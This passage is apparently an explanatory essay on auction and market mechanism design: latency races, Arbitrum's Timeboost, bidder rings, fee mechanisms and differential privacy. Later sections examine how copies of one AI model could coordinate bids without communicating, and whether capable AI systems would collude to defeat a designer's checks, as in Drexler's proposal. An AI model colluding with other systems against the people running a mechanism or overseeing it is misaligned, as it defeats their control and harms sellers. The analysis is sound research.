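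1. A dealer offers to sell a share for $10.01. Five other trading firms watch the same market with equally fast equipment.
2. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago. All six firms see it at once and know that the share is now worth $10.05, so the dealer's offer is out of date.
3. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer. The other five send orders to buy at $10.01.
4. The exchange processes the six messages one after another. Each is equally likely to come first, so the dealer escapes one time in six. The rest of the time, a rival buys the share for 4 cents less than it is worth.

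With *N* equally fast firms, the chance that a rival beats the dealer is (*N* − 1)/*N*. Here it is 5/6, so the dealer loses 3.3 cents on average each time the price jumps. The dealer also gives up a one-in-six chance of winning 4 cents as a buyer in the race, which is worth 0.7 cents on average. It will make offers only if ordinary investors pay enough to cover both amounts, which add up to 4 cents for any *N*. If 20 ordinary trades take place between jumps, each costs the investor 0.2 cents more.

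A firm that becomes a microsecond faster than the rest wins every race until the others catch up. After that, no firm has an advantage, and they all have more expensive equipment.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges use frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for 100 milliseconds, for example, and then processes them together at a single price. Suppose the dealer is 0.1 milliseconds slower than its rivals. It loses every race under continuous trading, but in a batch auction its slowness matters only if the deadline falls in the 0.1 milliseconds between the rivals' messages and its own, which happens 0.1% of the time.

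Even if the dealer fails to cancel, its rivals now have to compete on price rather than speed. They bid each other up to about $10.05, so the dealer loses almost nothing. This second protection works only if at least two rivals reach the exchange before the deadline and don't cooperate with each other.

### What the races cost in London

Researchers long had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used a legal power of the British financial regulator to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data cover the 350 largest British companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They counted a race whenever several firms tried to take or cancel the same quote at almost the same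 moment and some succeeded while others failed. They estimated the value of winning by comparing the price in the race with the market price a short time later.

Each of the 100 largest companies' shares averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 4% of the time, the winner's message had arrived after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% under the broadest definition.

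The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money one second later. The top three firms won 55% of races, and the top six won 82%. These six did about 80% of the trading against out-of-date quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes, so on balance they profited at other traders' expense.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They estimate that eliminating it would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, because investors in their data paid just over 3 basis points in total. Extrapolated to stock markets worldwide, the tax comes to around $5 billion a year. These figures describe 2015, and equipment and trading firms have changed since then. The 17% is also what investors would save if races stopped and nothing else changed, so it leaves out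 any costs of the new format.

### Selling the head start

A designer could also sell priority instead of abolishing it. Arbitrum is a blockchain network that processes transactions separately from the main Ethereum network and then posts the results there. A single computer orders the transactions, and until April 2025 it did so by time of arrival. When the price of a cryptocurrency moves on a large conventional exchange such as Binance, automated exchanges on Arbitrum still offer the old price for a moment, and the first trader to reach them profits.

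Delays on a public network are partly random, so a trader can improve its odds by sending many copies of the same transaction, though each failed copy costs a fee. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model this as a raffle in which each copy is a ticket. If five traders compete for a profit of 100, each spends 16 on copies in equilibrium, so together they spend 80 and keep 20.

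On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which holds a sealed-bid second-price auction every minute for use of a fast lane during the next minute. The computer that orders transactions processes the winner's on arrival and delays everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. In Capponi and Zhu's model, traders who lose the auction have worse odds, so they send fewer copies of their transactions. The winner sends more, but the total falls, and the network's revenue rises.

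Capponi and Zhu tested this by counting bursts of identical transactions on Arbitrum and four similar networks for two months before and two months after the launch. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations. When they compared Arbitrum with its own past, they estimated a fall of between 36% and 44%, depending on what they controlled for. Only one network adopted the system, so something else that happened on Arbitrum that spring could explain part of the fall.

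Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, conclude by contrast that Timeboost doesn't effectively reduce spam. In their data, which now run to April 2026, 30.49% of fast-lane transactions failed. But a failed transaction isn't necessarily a duplicate, because a trader's only attempt also fails if it arrives too late. Across the whole network, the failure rate in their data fell slightly, from 13.83% before the launch to 12.61% afterwards. Fast-lane failures also increased sharply after February 2026, long after Capponi and Zhu's data end. The two studies are therefore compatible. Timeboost probably reduced duplication, at least at first, but many fast-lane transactions still failed.

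Messias and Ferreira Torres also found that three companies won 99.74% of the auctions. Two of them, Wintermute and Selini Capital, are trading firms. The third, Kairos, resells access to the fast lane one transaction at a time. This concentration is not a failure in itself, because a second-price auction is supposed to give the item to whoever values it most, and a few firms also dominated the races in London. It becomes a problem if the price depends on two firms continuing to bid against each other.

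The second-price format does less to remove the advantage of forecasting here than in the painting auction, because the fast lane's value isn't private. Any competent trader who held the lane would earn most of the same profit, so Ana's information about the next minute also matters to Ben. Suppose the lane will be worth either 10 or 30, with equal probability. Ana can forecast which, but Ben can't, so he bids the average of 20. When the lane is worth 30, Ana bids 30, pays 20 and gains 10. When it is worth 10, Ana bids 10, and Ben wins, pays 10 and breaks even. Ana's forecasts earn her an average of 5 a minute, whereas a forecast in the painting auction was worth nothing.

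Real bidders forecast minute-by-minute profits poorly. In *TimeBoost*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compared winning bids from August 2025 with each winner's estimated profit in the minute it had bought. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.32. Bids correlated better with profits from the previous minute (0.50), so bidders may have been assuming that the next minute would resemble the last. When the researchers averaged bids and added up profits over 30 minutes, the correlation exceeded 0.8.

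A later study, *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues, 2026), partly contradicts this. In its data, from August 2025 to February 2026, the correlation between bids and profits over 30-minute periods was only 0.34, but the correlation between their rankings was again about 0.8. The difference may arise because a few extremely profitable periods can weaken a straight-line relationship without much affecting a ranking. Bidders could tell good half-hours from bad ones but could not predict how profitable the best would be.

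According to the 2026 study, the auction stopped being competitive on 12 February 2026, when Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding and began to use a dedicated service that Kairos had offered traders for the most common type of trade. Arbitrum responded by raising the minimum price, but almost nobody bid, and it lowered the minimum again a week later.

| Period in 2026 | Minimum price in Ether | Auctions with a bid | Won by Kairos | Auction payments as a share of the two traders' profits |
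|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 0.001 | 17,065 | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| 12–18 February | 0.001 | 8,593 | 99.6% | 5.8% |
| 18–25 February | 0.0075 | 194 | 23.7% | 0.4% |
| 25 February–12 March | 0.001 | 21,837 | 78.4% | 6.0% |

The winner paid 62.7% of its own bid before the change and 14.8% in the last period. This drop exaggerates the damage, because by then Kairos was bidding much more than before while its rivals bid close to the minimum. Payments to Arbitrum as a share of profits from the fast lane alone fell by about half, from 12.5% to 6.7%.

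The researchers think weaker competition is the best explanation, because the same two firms dominated and their profits stayed about the same. If resale had put the lane to better use, new kinds of trader should have appeared and total profits should have risen. The researchers don't claim that the two firms had an explicit agreement. They also couldn't see what the firms paid Kairos, so outsiders don't know who kept the savings.

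This also explains why the studies' findings on revenue differ. Capponi and Zhu found that revenue rose in the first two months, while Messias and Ferreira Torres, with a year of data, found that it later collapsed.

### Objections to batching

Unlike a sale of priority, which preserves a head start, a batch auction is meant to make one nearly worthless. It also delays orders, by 50 milliseconds on average if batches clear every 100 milliseconds. A pension fund wouldn't notice, but a dealer who offsets every trade on another exchange risks prices moving there before the batch clears. The dealer will charge investors for that risk, which cancels some of the 17% saving. And if only one exchange uses batches, traders who want an immediate answer can go elsewhere.

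Capponi and Zhu also mention the concern that exchanges resist reforms that would end the races, because they earn money from fast connections and from space for traders' computers beside their own. Timeboost avoids this problem by giving the platform the proceeds. In Capponi and Zhu's model, however, revenue rises with the length of the head start, so a platform that wants more money has a reason to delay everyone else for longer.

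Traders could also race to meet each batch's deadline, but this would seldom decide a trade if news arrived at random times. Races in London were usually won by 5 to 10 microseconds, and a deadline would fall inside such a gap once in 10,000 to 20,000 races. At 537 races a day for each share, that is once every 19 to 37 trading days.

News may not arrive at random, though. On Arbitrum, Öz and colleagues found a burst of trades near the start of each clock minute, possibly from programs that run on a schedule. A trader might also create news by making a large trade in Chicago just before a deadline in London. An exchange could make this harder by ending each batch at an unpredictable moment.

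Late bidding like that on eBay is less of a worry if the exchange keeps orders secret until the batch clears. Traders would still wait as long as possible to learn more about prices elsewhere, but they couldn't gain by bidding too late for rivals to respond.

### Faster hardware and better strategy

Greater intelligence helps a trader little during a race. Everyone already knows that the dealer's offer is too low, and even a millisecond of thinking takes at least a hundred times as long as the usual winning margin. Intelligence helps more with preparation, such as designing faster chips or finding new pairs of prices that move together. If the rest of the market soon learns of these pairs, traders will race to exploit them too, and batching will handle those races in the same way as the others.

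Batching does much less against a trader who knows something that others don't. Suppose Ana's system works out from shipping records that the share is worth $10.05, and nobody else has noticed. The dealer doesn't cancel, and no rival bids against her, so she buys the share for about $10.01 whether or not the exchange uses batches. She keeps this advantage until someone else reaches the same conclusion. If Ben's system does so in time for the same batch, they bid the price up, and most of the gain goes to the dealer.

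Trading in batches may shift the advantage from fast traders to clever ones. A system that needs 50 milliseconds longer than its rivals to analyse the news would lose every race under continuous trading. If orders were batched every 100 milliseconds, its orders would enter the same batch as the fastest trader's half the time.

Timeboost gives a superhuman strategist even more opportunity, because bidders have to value each minute before it starts. In the August 2025 data on trades in the main cryptocurrency pair, the size of price movements during a minute explained about a third of the variation in profit, while the auction price explained only 3%. A bidder who could predict those movements would know which minutes were worth buying. But a perfect forecaster would still have to outbid any rivals, and on Arbitrum the auction price fell most when the two main traders stopped bidding seriously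 against each other.

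## Whether side deals can be prevented

Strategy-proofness guarantees only that no participant can gain by changing its own report while the others keep theirs fixed. A side deal can change several reports at once. It is an agreement among participants, open or tacit, that the mechanism does not detect or enforce. Arbitrum's second-price auction, for example, gave no protection once two firms stopped competing.

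### A ring in the painting auction

Ana values the painting at 10, Ben at 8 and Cleo at 3. If all three bid honestly in the second-price auction, Ana pays 8 and gains 2. If Ben agrees to stay out, Ana still bids 10, but she pays only Cleo's bid of 3. The seller loses 5, which Ana and Ben can share. If Ana pays Ben 2.50, she gains 4.50 instead of 2, and he gains 2.50 instead of nothing. The sale is still 100% efficient, because the painting goes to Ana, who values it most.

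If Ben took the money and bid anyway, he would have to pay 10 to win, because Ana is still bidding 10. The painting is worth 8 to him, so he would lose 2 even if nobody found out he had cheated. As long as Ana pays him in advance, the ring needs no enforcement.

In a first-price auction, Ana saves money only if she bids low, say 3.10. Ben can then bid 3.20, win and gain 4.80, nearly twice what she offered him. To be safe from him she would have to bid about 8, which would leave nothing to share. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed first-price ones, and suggested that this may help explain why sellers so often use sealed first-price auctions. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) similarly found that a ring that can't control its members' bids can still end all competition among them in a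 second-price auction, but not in a first-price one.

Idowu and colleagues report that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then cheat without immediate detection. But secrecy alone isn't enough, because a sealed second-price auction hides Ben's cheating just as well and he still has nothing to gain from it.

*Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (Von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) shows that the ring doesn't even need to pick the member who values the painting most. If it is Ben's turn to win, he bids 20, Ana stays out, and he pays 3. If Ana breaks the agreement by outbidding him, she has to pay 20. The usual argument for the second-price auction assumes that nobody makes a dominated bid such as 20, but a ring gives Ben a good reason to make one.

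So a designer who chooses the second-price format to make forecasting useless also gets the format that is easier to rig. She can reduce what the ring saves by setting a minimum price. With a minimum of 7, the ring saves only 1, as it would if an independent bidder valued the painting at 7.

### What it costs to resist groups

A mechanism is group strategy-proof if no group can gain by misreporting together. In one version of the definition, a group gains only if every member ends up strictly better off. The second-price auction passes that test, because only one member of a ring can win the painting. It fails once members can pay each other, since what matters then is the group's total. The condition becomes

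Σ *U*ᵢ(*v*, *r*) ≥ Σ *U*ᵢ(*b*, *r*),

where the sums run over the members of the group, *v* is the list of their true values, *b* is any list of bids they could submit instead, and *r* is the list of everyone else's bids. For Ana and Ben, the left side is 2 and the right side can be as high as 7.

*On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) studies this condition for public projects. In an example based on one in the paper, three neighbours are deciding whether to build a footbridge, which is worth −3 to the first and 1 to each of the others. They build it if the stated values add up to at least zero, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the others' stated loss. Honest reports add up to −1, so they don't build it. But if the two supporters each claim 3, the total is 3 and the bridge is built. Neither supporter pays the tax, because without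 one supporter's report the total would be zero and the bridge would still be built. The supporters gain 1 each, and the first neighbour loses 3.

Green and Laffont proved that changing the taxes can't solve this. For any group size, no mechanism that always makes the efficient decision can deter both lies by individuals and lies by groups of that size. The exception is when the designer knows exactly who belongs to which group and can treat each group as one participant. In the painting auction, Ana and Ben would then honestly bid 10 as a single bidder, but they would still pay 3, so the seller would not recover the lost money.

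They also found that in a large population, any small group is very unlikely to gain much per member by lying together. "Small" here means somewhat below the square root of the population, or fewer than 100 people out of 10,000. The supporters' lie, for example, is risky because if the first neighbour had reported −5, they would each have paid 2 for a bridge worth 1 to them. But the large-population result assumes that the group knows only the general distribution of other people's reports. A superhuman forecaster might recognise the rare occasions when a joint lie would change the decision, and AI agents might be able to organise much larger groups.

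*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) proposes making collusion harmless instead of preventing it. In an example adapted from the paper's, two suppliers compete for a job, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90. In the purchasing version of a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and the buyer pays the higher bid, which averages 60.

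Suppose the suppliers' costs are 30 and 60. They can first hold a private auction for the right to bid unopposed, which the cheaper supplier wins by offering its rival 20. The rival then bids 90, so the buyer pays 90 instead of 60. After paying its rival, the cheaper supplier gains 40 instead of 30, and the rival gets 20 instead of nothing.

In Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer instead pays a fixed 60 to the losing bidder, who must pay the winner's bid to the winner. In equilibrium the suppliers bid 55 and 65, so the loser passes on 55 and keeps 5, and the winner gains 25 after covering the cost of the job. Their combined profit is 60 minus that cost. The cheaper supplier is already doing the job, so no side deal could increase their combined profit, and the buyer would still pay 60 if they colluded.

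Protecting the buyer from collusion in this way leaves suppliers without a dominant strategy, so forecasting a rival's bid becomes profitable again. A bid of 55 is best only on average, given the odds on the rival's cost. If the cheaper supplier can predict that its rival will bid 65, it can bid just under 65 and gain almost 35. Che and Kim acknowledge that their mechanisms generally can't give every participant a dominant strategy.

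It also requires participants who don't mind risk and who can't agree in advance to stay away. If both suppliers have costs above 60, they would do better to refuse the job together. *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) relaxes the second requirement for sales of a single object. It finds that a seller can do as well as she would without collusion if at least one bidder is outside the colluding ring, if there are several rings, or if her best auction would sometimes leave the object unsold anyway. Otherwise she sometimes has to refuse to sell to ring members at all. When participants' information is correlated, even the best collusion-proof mechanism can lose some efficiency, as it does in the public-good setting that Laffont and Martimort studied in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000).

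### Deals with the operator

A ring may also include the seller. In the painting auction, she could ask Ben to raise his bid from 8 to 9.99, so that Ana pays 1.99 more, and share the gain with him. She could get the same money by inventing a bid, but Ben's bid would pass a check that every bid came from a genuine bidder.

Blockchains make side deals easy. Users bid for space in the next block of transactions, and a block producer decides which bids to include. Users and the producer can bind themselves to a deal with a smart contract, a program that the blockchain runs automatically.

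Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, asked for a fee auction with two properties. Honest bidding should be dominant for users, and no deal between the producer and a single user should increase their joint gain. They proved that if space in the block is limited, the only mechanism with both properties is one that never accepts any transaction. The argument, in outline, is as follows:

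1. If honesty is dominant, Ana's fee can't depend on her own bid, as long as the bid is high enough to get her in. If the producer's income did depend on it, the two could agree on whichever bid gave the producer most, at no cost to her. A sudden jump in income at the point where she just gets in would also be worth exploiting, because she would lose almost nothing by bidding slightly above or below her value. So the producer's income can't depend on her bid at all.
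2. The same is true of every user. Lowering all the bids to zero, one after another, therefore never changes the producer's income. When every bid is zero the income is zero, so it must always be zero.
3. Suppose that a bid of 5 gets in under some set of bids. On a busy day, more users than the block can hold each value a place at 5.01, and Ben is one of those who miss out. The producer can ignore the real bids and recreate the earlier set, with Ben bidding 5. Ben gets in and gains at least 0.01. The producer, who earns nothing in any case, loses nothing.

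The proof holds even if the mechanism uses randomness or destroys part of the fees, but it depends on block space being limited. Since 2021 Ethereum has charged a base fee and destroyed it, which leaves the block producer little to share with anyone. This works well when the block has room for everyone willing to pay the fee. At busy times users compete by adding tips, and the system behaves like a first-price auction.

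The proof also assumes that an unsuccessful bid costs nothing. On some blockchains users can't withdraw a bid, so an inflated one may succeed later and cost them money. Chung and Shi's "burning second-price auction" relies on this risk. Suppose a block has four places and the bids are 10, 8, 5 and 3. The two highest get in and pay 5 each. The producer receives 5 + 3 = 8, and the software destroys the other 2. If the third user raised her bid from 5 to 7, the producer would earn 2 more, but she might later have to pay 7 for something worth 5 to her, and in the worst case that loss cancels the gain.

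This protection uses up space, since half the block in the example holds bids that only set the price. To resist a producer who colludes with three users, the auction can accept at most a random third of the bids it would otherwise accept.

Weakening the requirement doesn't help much. One weaker version rules out only deals in which the producer and the users take money from the protocol, and allows some that hurt other users. Even so, Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, proved that no useful mechanism without randomness meets it while also keeping users and the producer honest. Chung and Roughgarden (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, extended the impossibility to mechanisms with randomness. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) argues for a cryptographic auction in which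 winners pay the highest losing bid, even though that auction doesn't fully resist collusion.

### Binding commitments

Smart contracts can also help bidders collude against the seller. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack in which one bidder makes a public, binding commitment and the others find it worthwhile to go along.

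Suppose the seller has two identical prints, worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 6 to Cleo. The two highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid. Ana publishes a contract that commits her to bid 0.02 if Ben and Cleo bind themselves to bid 0.01, and to bid 10 if either refuses. If they accept, Ana gets one print, and a coin toss between Ben and Cleo decides who gets the other.

| | Everyone bids honestly | Everyone joins Ana's contract |
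|---|---|---|
| Ana's gain | 4 | About 10 |
| Ben's average gain | 2 | About 4 |
| Cleo's average gain | 0 | About 3 |
| Seller's revenue | 12 | 0.02 |

All three bidders are better off, and they don't have to trust or pay each other. An honest bid is still the best reply to any fixed set of rival bids, but here the bids depend on who signs. If Ben refuses, Ana's bid rises from 0.02 to 10 and the auction goes back to normal.

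The attack requires at least three bidders, at least two identical items, and values that are fairly similar and roughly known. If a print were worth only 3 to Cleo, for example, Ben would gain 5 in the honest auction, so he would refuse a coin toss worth 4. However, Landis and Schwartzbach show that with many bidders and evenly spread values, the conditions almost always hold if bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. If a few bidders have unusually high values, the leader can win them over by guaranteeing each of them an item.

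A minimum price helps here too. If it is above 4, Ben expects to gain less than 2 from the coin toss, so he prefers the honest auction. Changing to a first-price format doesn't help, because the same attack works there. Ben could have cheated Ana in a first-price ring, but a binding contract prevents that. Landis and Schwartzbach note that bidders could also make their commitments credible without a blockchain, by staking money or a reputation. They add that such attacks may matter for predicting what advanced AI systems with internet access will do.

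### Copies of one model

Bidders who use the same AI model might coordinate without any message, payment or contract. Suppose Ana and Ben each value the painting at 10, and Cleo bids 3. Copies of one model bid for Ana and Ben, and each copy can bid only 10 or 4. If both bid 10, the winner pays 10 and nobody gains. If both bid 4, a coin toss picks the winner, who pays 4, so each gains 3 on average. If one bids 10 and the other 4, the high bidder gains 6 and the other gets nothing.

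By the dominance argument, Ana's copy should bid 10, because that is at least as good whatever Ben's copy does. Causal decision theory, which ranks choices by their effects, also recommends 10, because Ana's bid has no effect on Ben's. Evidential decision theory ranks choices by what they are evidence of. Two copies with the same instructions and information will probably reach the same decision, so a bid of 10 from Ana's copy is evidence that Ben's will bid 10 too. If the copies match with probability *p*, the average gain is 3*p* from bidding 4 and 6(1 − *p*) from bidding 10, so evidential decision theory favours the low bid when *p* is above two thirds. Functional decision theory can also favour the low bid, because under it an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its own decision procedure.

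Philosophers have long argued about this choice, often using a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. Strategy-proofness can't settle the argument because it is defined with the rivals' bids held fixed, and philosophers disagree about whether a copy should treat its rivals' bids as fixed.

If Ana's value is 10 and Ben's is 8, their copies have different information and won't simply make the same bid. They could still arrive at the same policy, such as bidding half the value, without making any agreement for an investigator to find. Ana would then bid 5 and pay Ben's bid of 4 instead of 8.

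So far there is little sign that AI bidders coordinate in one-off auctions. The bidders in each of Zhu, Shah and Parkes's auctions were copies of one model, yet the newer models still bid almost exactly their values, though the researchers were testing auction formats rather than coordination. Most experiments in which AI agents keep prices high involve repeated play.

### Whether many AI systems would collude

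Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that sufficiently intelligent AI systems need not collude, though some AI safety researchers expect them to, almost whatever their designers do. He proposed having AI systems answer questions and check each other's answers, so that people could use advice from systems they don't trust individually. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement, lists conditions that make collusion fragile: many participants, a scheme that fails if anyone defects, differences in history and goals, limited communication, one-off decisions and little shared knowledge of the situation.

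Having more participants makes a side deal much harder to sustain if they decide independently. Suppose a deal needs every system to join, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. With 20 systems the deal holds 36% of the time, and with 100 it holds less than 1% of the time. If all 100 are copies that always decide alike, it holds 95% of the time, so preventing side deals this way requires diverse systems as well as many of them.

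An open auction meets far fewer of these conditions than Drexler's system of advisers:

| Condition | Advisers arranged by a designer | Open auction |
|---|---|---|
| One defector is enough to stop the scheme | A single critic may expose a false answer | The two highest bidders can form a ring without the rest |
| Participants differ | The designer picks different systems and gives them opposing tasks | Bidders may all hire the same model |
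| Communication is limited | The designer controls the channels | Bidders can talk elsewhere |
| Decisions are one-off | Each system answers without a record of earlier rounds | The same bidders may meet every day |

Critics reply that a designer is unlikely to have blocked every way for 20 systems to cooperate if they are much cleverer than she is and would all gain from it. Each system might predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. The systems wouldn't need similar goals, since almost any two can gain from a deal unless their goals are exactly opposed. For example, Ana and Ben want the same painting, but they can still split 5 at the seller's expense.

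Drexler argues only that some arrangements prevent collusion, which is a narrower claim than this reply suggests, and it can be true even if other arrangements fail. His argument is a good reason to look for arrangements that work, but an auctioneer needs to know whether hers is one of them. Some people who find Drexler convincing about large, carefully arranged groups still expect two unconstrained systems to collude once they are capable enough, and two bidders are enough to form a ring in the painting auction.

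An auctioneer can still create some of Drexler's conditions by attracting independent bidders, selling in one-off auctions and keeping the bids secret. She could also charge winners their own bids, which would give Ben a reason to betray Ana, provided no contract binds him. But both of them would again profit from forecasting each other's bids.

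## Whether repeated play leaks what truthful bids reveal

Even a bidder with nobody to collude with has to think about later auctions, because an honest bid shows the seller how much she values the item. Suppose a seller holds a second-price auction every week for an advertising slot on a website. The slot is worth 10 to Ana and 4 to her only rival, and both bid honestly. In the first week Ana pays 4 and gains 6. After seeing Ana's bid of 10, the seller sets a minimum price of 9 for the second week. Ana bids 10 again, pays 9 and gains 1.

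Each auction is still strategy-proof on its own. Once the minimum is 9, Ana can do no better that week than to bid 10. But over a series of auctions, honest bidding can be a poor strategy. Suppose the seller always sets the next minimum at 90% of the last winning bid. Over ten weeks, honest bidding gains Ana 6 + 9 × 1 = 15. If she bids 5 every week, she pays 4 the first time and 4.50 after that, and gains 6 + 9 × 5.50 = 55.50. But in a week when somebody else bids 7, her low bid loses her a slot that would have gained her 3. Her best bid therefore depends on how often such rivals turn up and how the seller reacts to the bids, so forecasting is valuable again.

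Economists call this the ratchet effect. A factory manager faces the same problem if head office raises her target every time she meets it.

The sealed second-price auction is often called the Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. To explain why sellers seldom used it despite its theoretical advantages, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, pointed to fear of cheating and especially to bidders' reasons for not revealing their values. People other than the seller can also exploit that information. Suppose a builder wins a contract by honestly bidding her costs of 60 and, under second-price rules, is paid her rival's bid of 90. If the bids are public, her subcontractors know that she has 30 to spare and can ask for some of it.

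It is hard to tell how much each reason contributes to the format's rarity. The advertising exchanges that dropped it did so partly because buyers wanted transparency, which suggests that fear of cheating mattered more than the ratchet effect. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists both lying auctioneers and the disclosure of sensitive information among the format's drawbacks for software agents.

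An ascending auction reveals less because the bidding stops at the second-highest value, so the highest stays hidden, as the online textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* points out. Here the rival quits at 4, and the seller learns only that Ana would pay more than 4. But the seller can find out the rest by raising the minimum to 5, then 6, then 7, until Ana refuses. This gives Ana a reason to refuse early. If she turns down the slot at 5 and the seller goes back to 4 for good, she has gained 18 after four weeks, compared with 14 if she had kept accepting. Traders on Arbitrum may also have been refusing early when almost nobody bid at the higher minimum price.

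### Limiting what one bid can change

A seller could reduce the problem by limiting how much any single bid affects her later prices. Computer scientists developed a measure of such influence to protect people's data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees only how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care. If the number goes up on the day a woman joins the company, the employer can guess that she is receiving it. Adding random noise to each count would hide the change.

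Let *M* be a rule that uses some randomness to turn people's reports into a result. Let *x* be a list of everyone's reports, and *x*′ the same list with one person's report changed. The rule satisfies differential privacy with parameter *ε* if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

for every such pair of lists and every set *S* of possible results. When *ε* is 0.1, e^*ε* is about 1.105, so changing one report can make a result at most 10.5% likelier. If the chance of a minimum price above 8 is 20% when Ana bids 5, it is at most 22.1% when she bids 10.

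This is a worst-case guarantee about observers. Suppose somebody thinks Ana's value is equally likely to be 5 or 10. After seeing one result at *ε* = 0.1, they can justifiably be at most 52.5% confident in either value. A superhuman analyst can't do better from the same result, because it doesn't contain enough evidence to justify more confidence.

McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that the same condition limits what a participant can gain by lying. Aaron Roth gives a short proof in his 2017 lecture notes of the same title. Suppose Ana's utility ranges from 0 for her worst possible result to 1 for her best. Her expected utility is *H* if she is honest and *L* if she lies.

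1. Under honesty, each result is at least e^(−*ε*) times as likely as it is under the lie.
2. Multiplying each probability by Ana's utility from that result and adding up gives *H* ≥ e^(−*ε*) × *L*.
3. Her gain from lying, *L* − *H*, is therefore at most (1 − e^(−*ε*)) × *L*. Since *L* can't exceed 1, the gain is at most 1 − e^(−*ε*), which is slightly less than *ε*.

At *ε* = 0.1 the limit is 0.095. The proof holds whatever Ana wants. Her utility can include next year's prices or what a subcontractor might demand, as long as her report affects them only through the result.

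### Choosing a price at random

Suppose a publisher can sell any number of copies of an e-book at no cost and wants to set one price. It asks buyers what the book is worth to them, then picks the price that would earn the most. Roth points out that this price will always equal some buyer's report. That buyer would have done better to report less.

McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism picks the price at random instead and favours prices that earn more. The chance of price *p* is

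Pr[*p*] = exp(*ε* × *R*(*p*) / 2Δ) ÷ Σ exp(*ε* × *R*(*q*) / 2Δ),

where *R*(*p*) is the revenue at price *p* according to the reports, the sum runs over every allowed price *q*, and Δ is the most that one report can change the revenue at any price.

Say that 60 buyers value the book at $12 and 40 value it at $7, and the publisher can charge $5 or $10. One report can change revenue by at most $10, so Δ is 10. With *ε* = 0.1:

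| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 | $600 | e^3 ≈ 20.1 | 62% |
| $5 | 100 | $500 | e^2.5 ≈ 12.2 | 38% |

Average revenue is $562, so the randomness costs the publisher $38. The cost matters much less in a large market. Roth's bound implies that with a million buyers, values of up to $1 and prices in steps of a millionth of a dollar, the publisher has a 99% chance of losing less than $370 compared with the best fixed price. With 100 buyers and prices in steps of a cent, the same bound allows a loss of $185, which is more than the $100 the buyers could pay in total.

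### When lying is almost free too

If one buyer who values the book at $12 claims to value it at $7, the chance of the high price falls from 62.2% to 61.1%. As long as she can buy at whichever price comes up, she gains about 6 cents on average.

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that a limit of this kind makes every report nearly as good as any other, so it gives nobody a reason to be honest. In a pricing example much like this one, they show that buyers can even gain slightly by lying. Claiming $7 lowers the expected price whatever the others report, so it is a dominant strategy. If all 100 buyers valued the book at $12, the publisher would earn $962 on average from honest reports, but only $538 if they all claimed $7.

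People might not bother to lie for 6 cents. A software agent that can work out the best lie with almost no effort has no such reason to hold back, and it may make thousands of purchases a day. An approximate guarantee therefore protects less against a superhuman strategist than against ordinary buyers.

One fix is to sell only to buyers whose reported value is at least the price, as Roth (2014) describes in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*. The buyer who claimed $7 now can't buy the book when the price is $10, though buying it would have left her $2 ahead. On average, her lie now costs her $1.16 instead of gaining her 6 cents.

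Nissim and colleagues hold buyers to their reports only occasionally. Suppose that 90% of the time the publisher uses the exponential mechanism and lets everyone buy freely. The other 10% of the time it sets the price at $5 or $10 by coin toss and sells only to buyers who reported that they would pay that price. A buyer who understates her value then loses 10 cents on average from the second part and gains less than 6 cents from the first, so honesty is a dominant strategy again. The publisher's average revenue falls by only about $1. Both parts are needed, because the coin toss ignores demand and the exponential mechanism alone rewards a small lie. However, a buyer who is refused could avoid the penalty by buying the book with a second account.

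### How the leak adds up

If Ana's value stays the same and she reports it every week, each week's price adds a little evidence about it. For independent results, the factors of e^*ε* multiply, so the *ε* values add, which Steinke calls basic composition. After 100 weeks at *ε* = 0.1, the total is 10, and the series of prices can be up to e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely under one value as under another. The observer who started at 50% could then be 99.995% sure.

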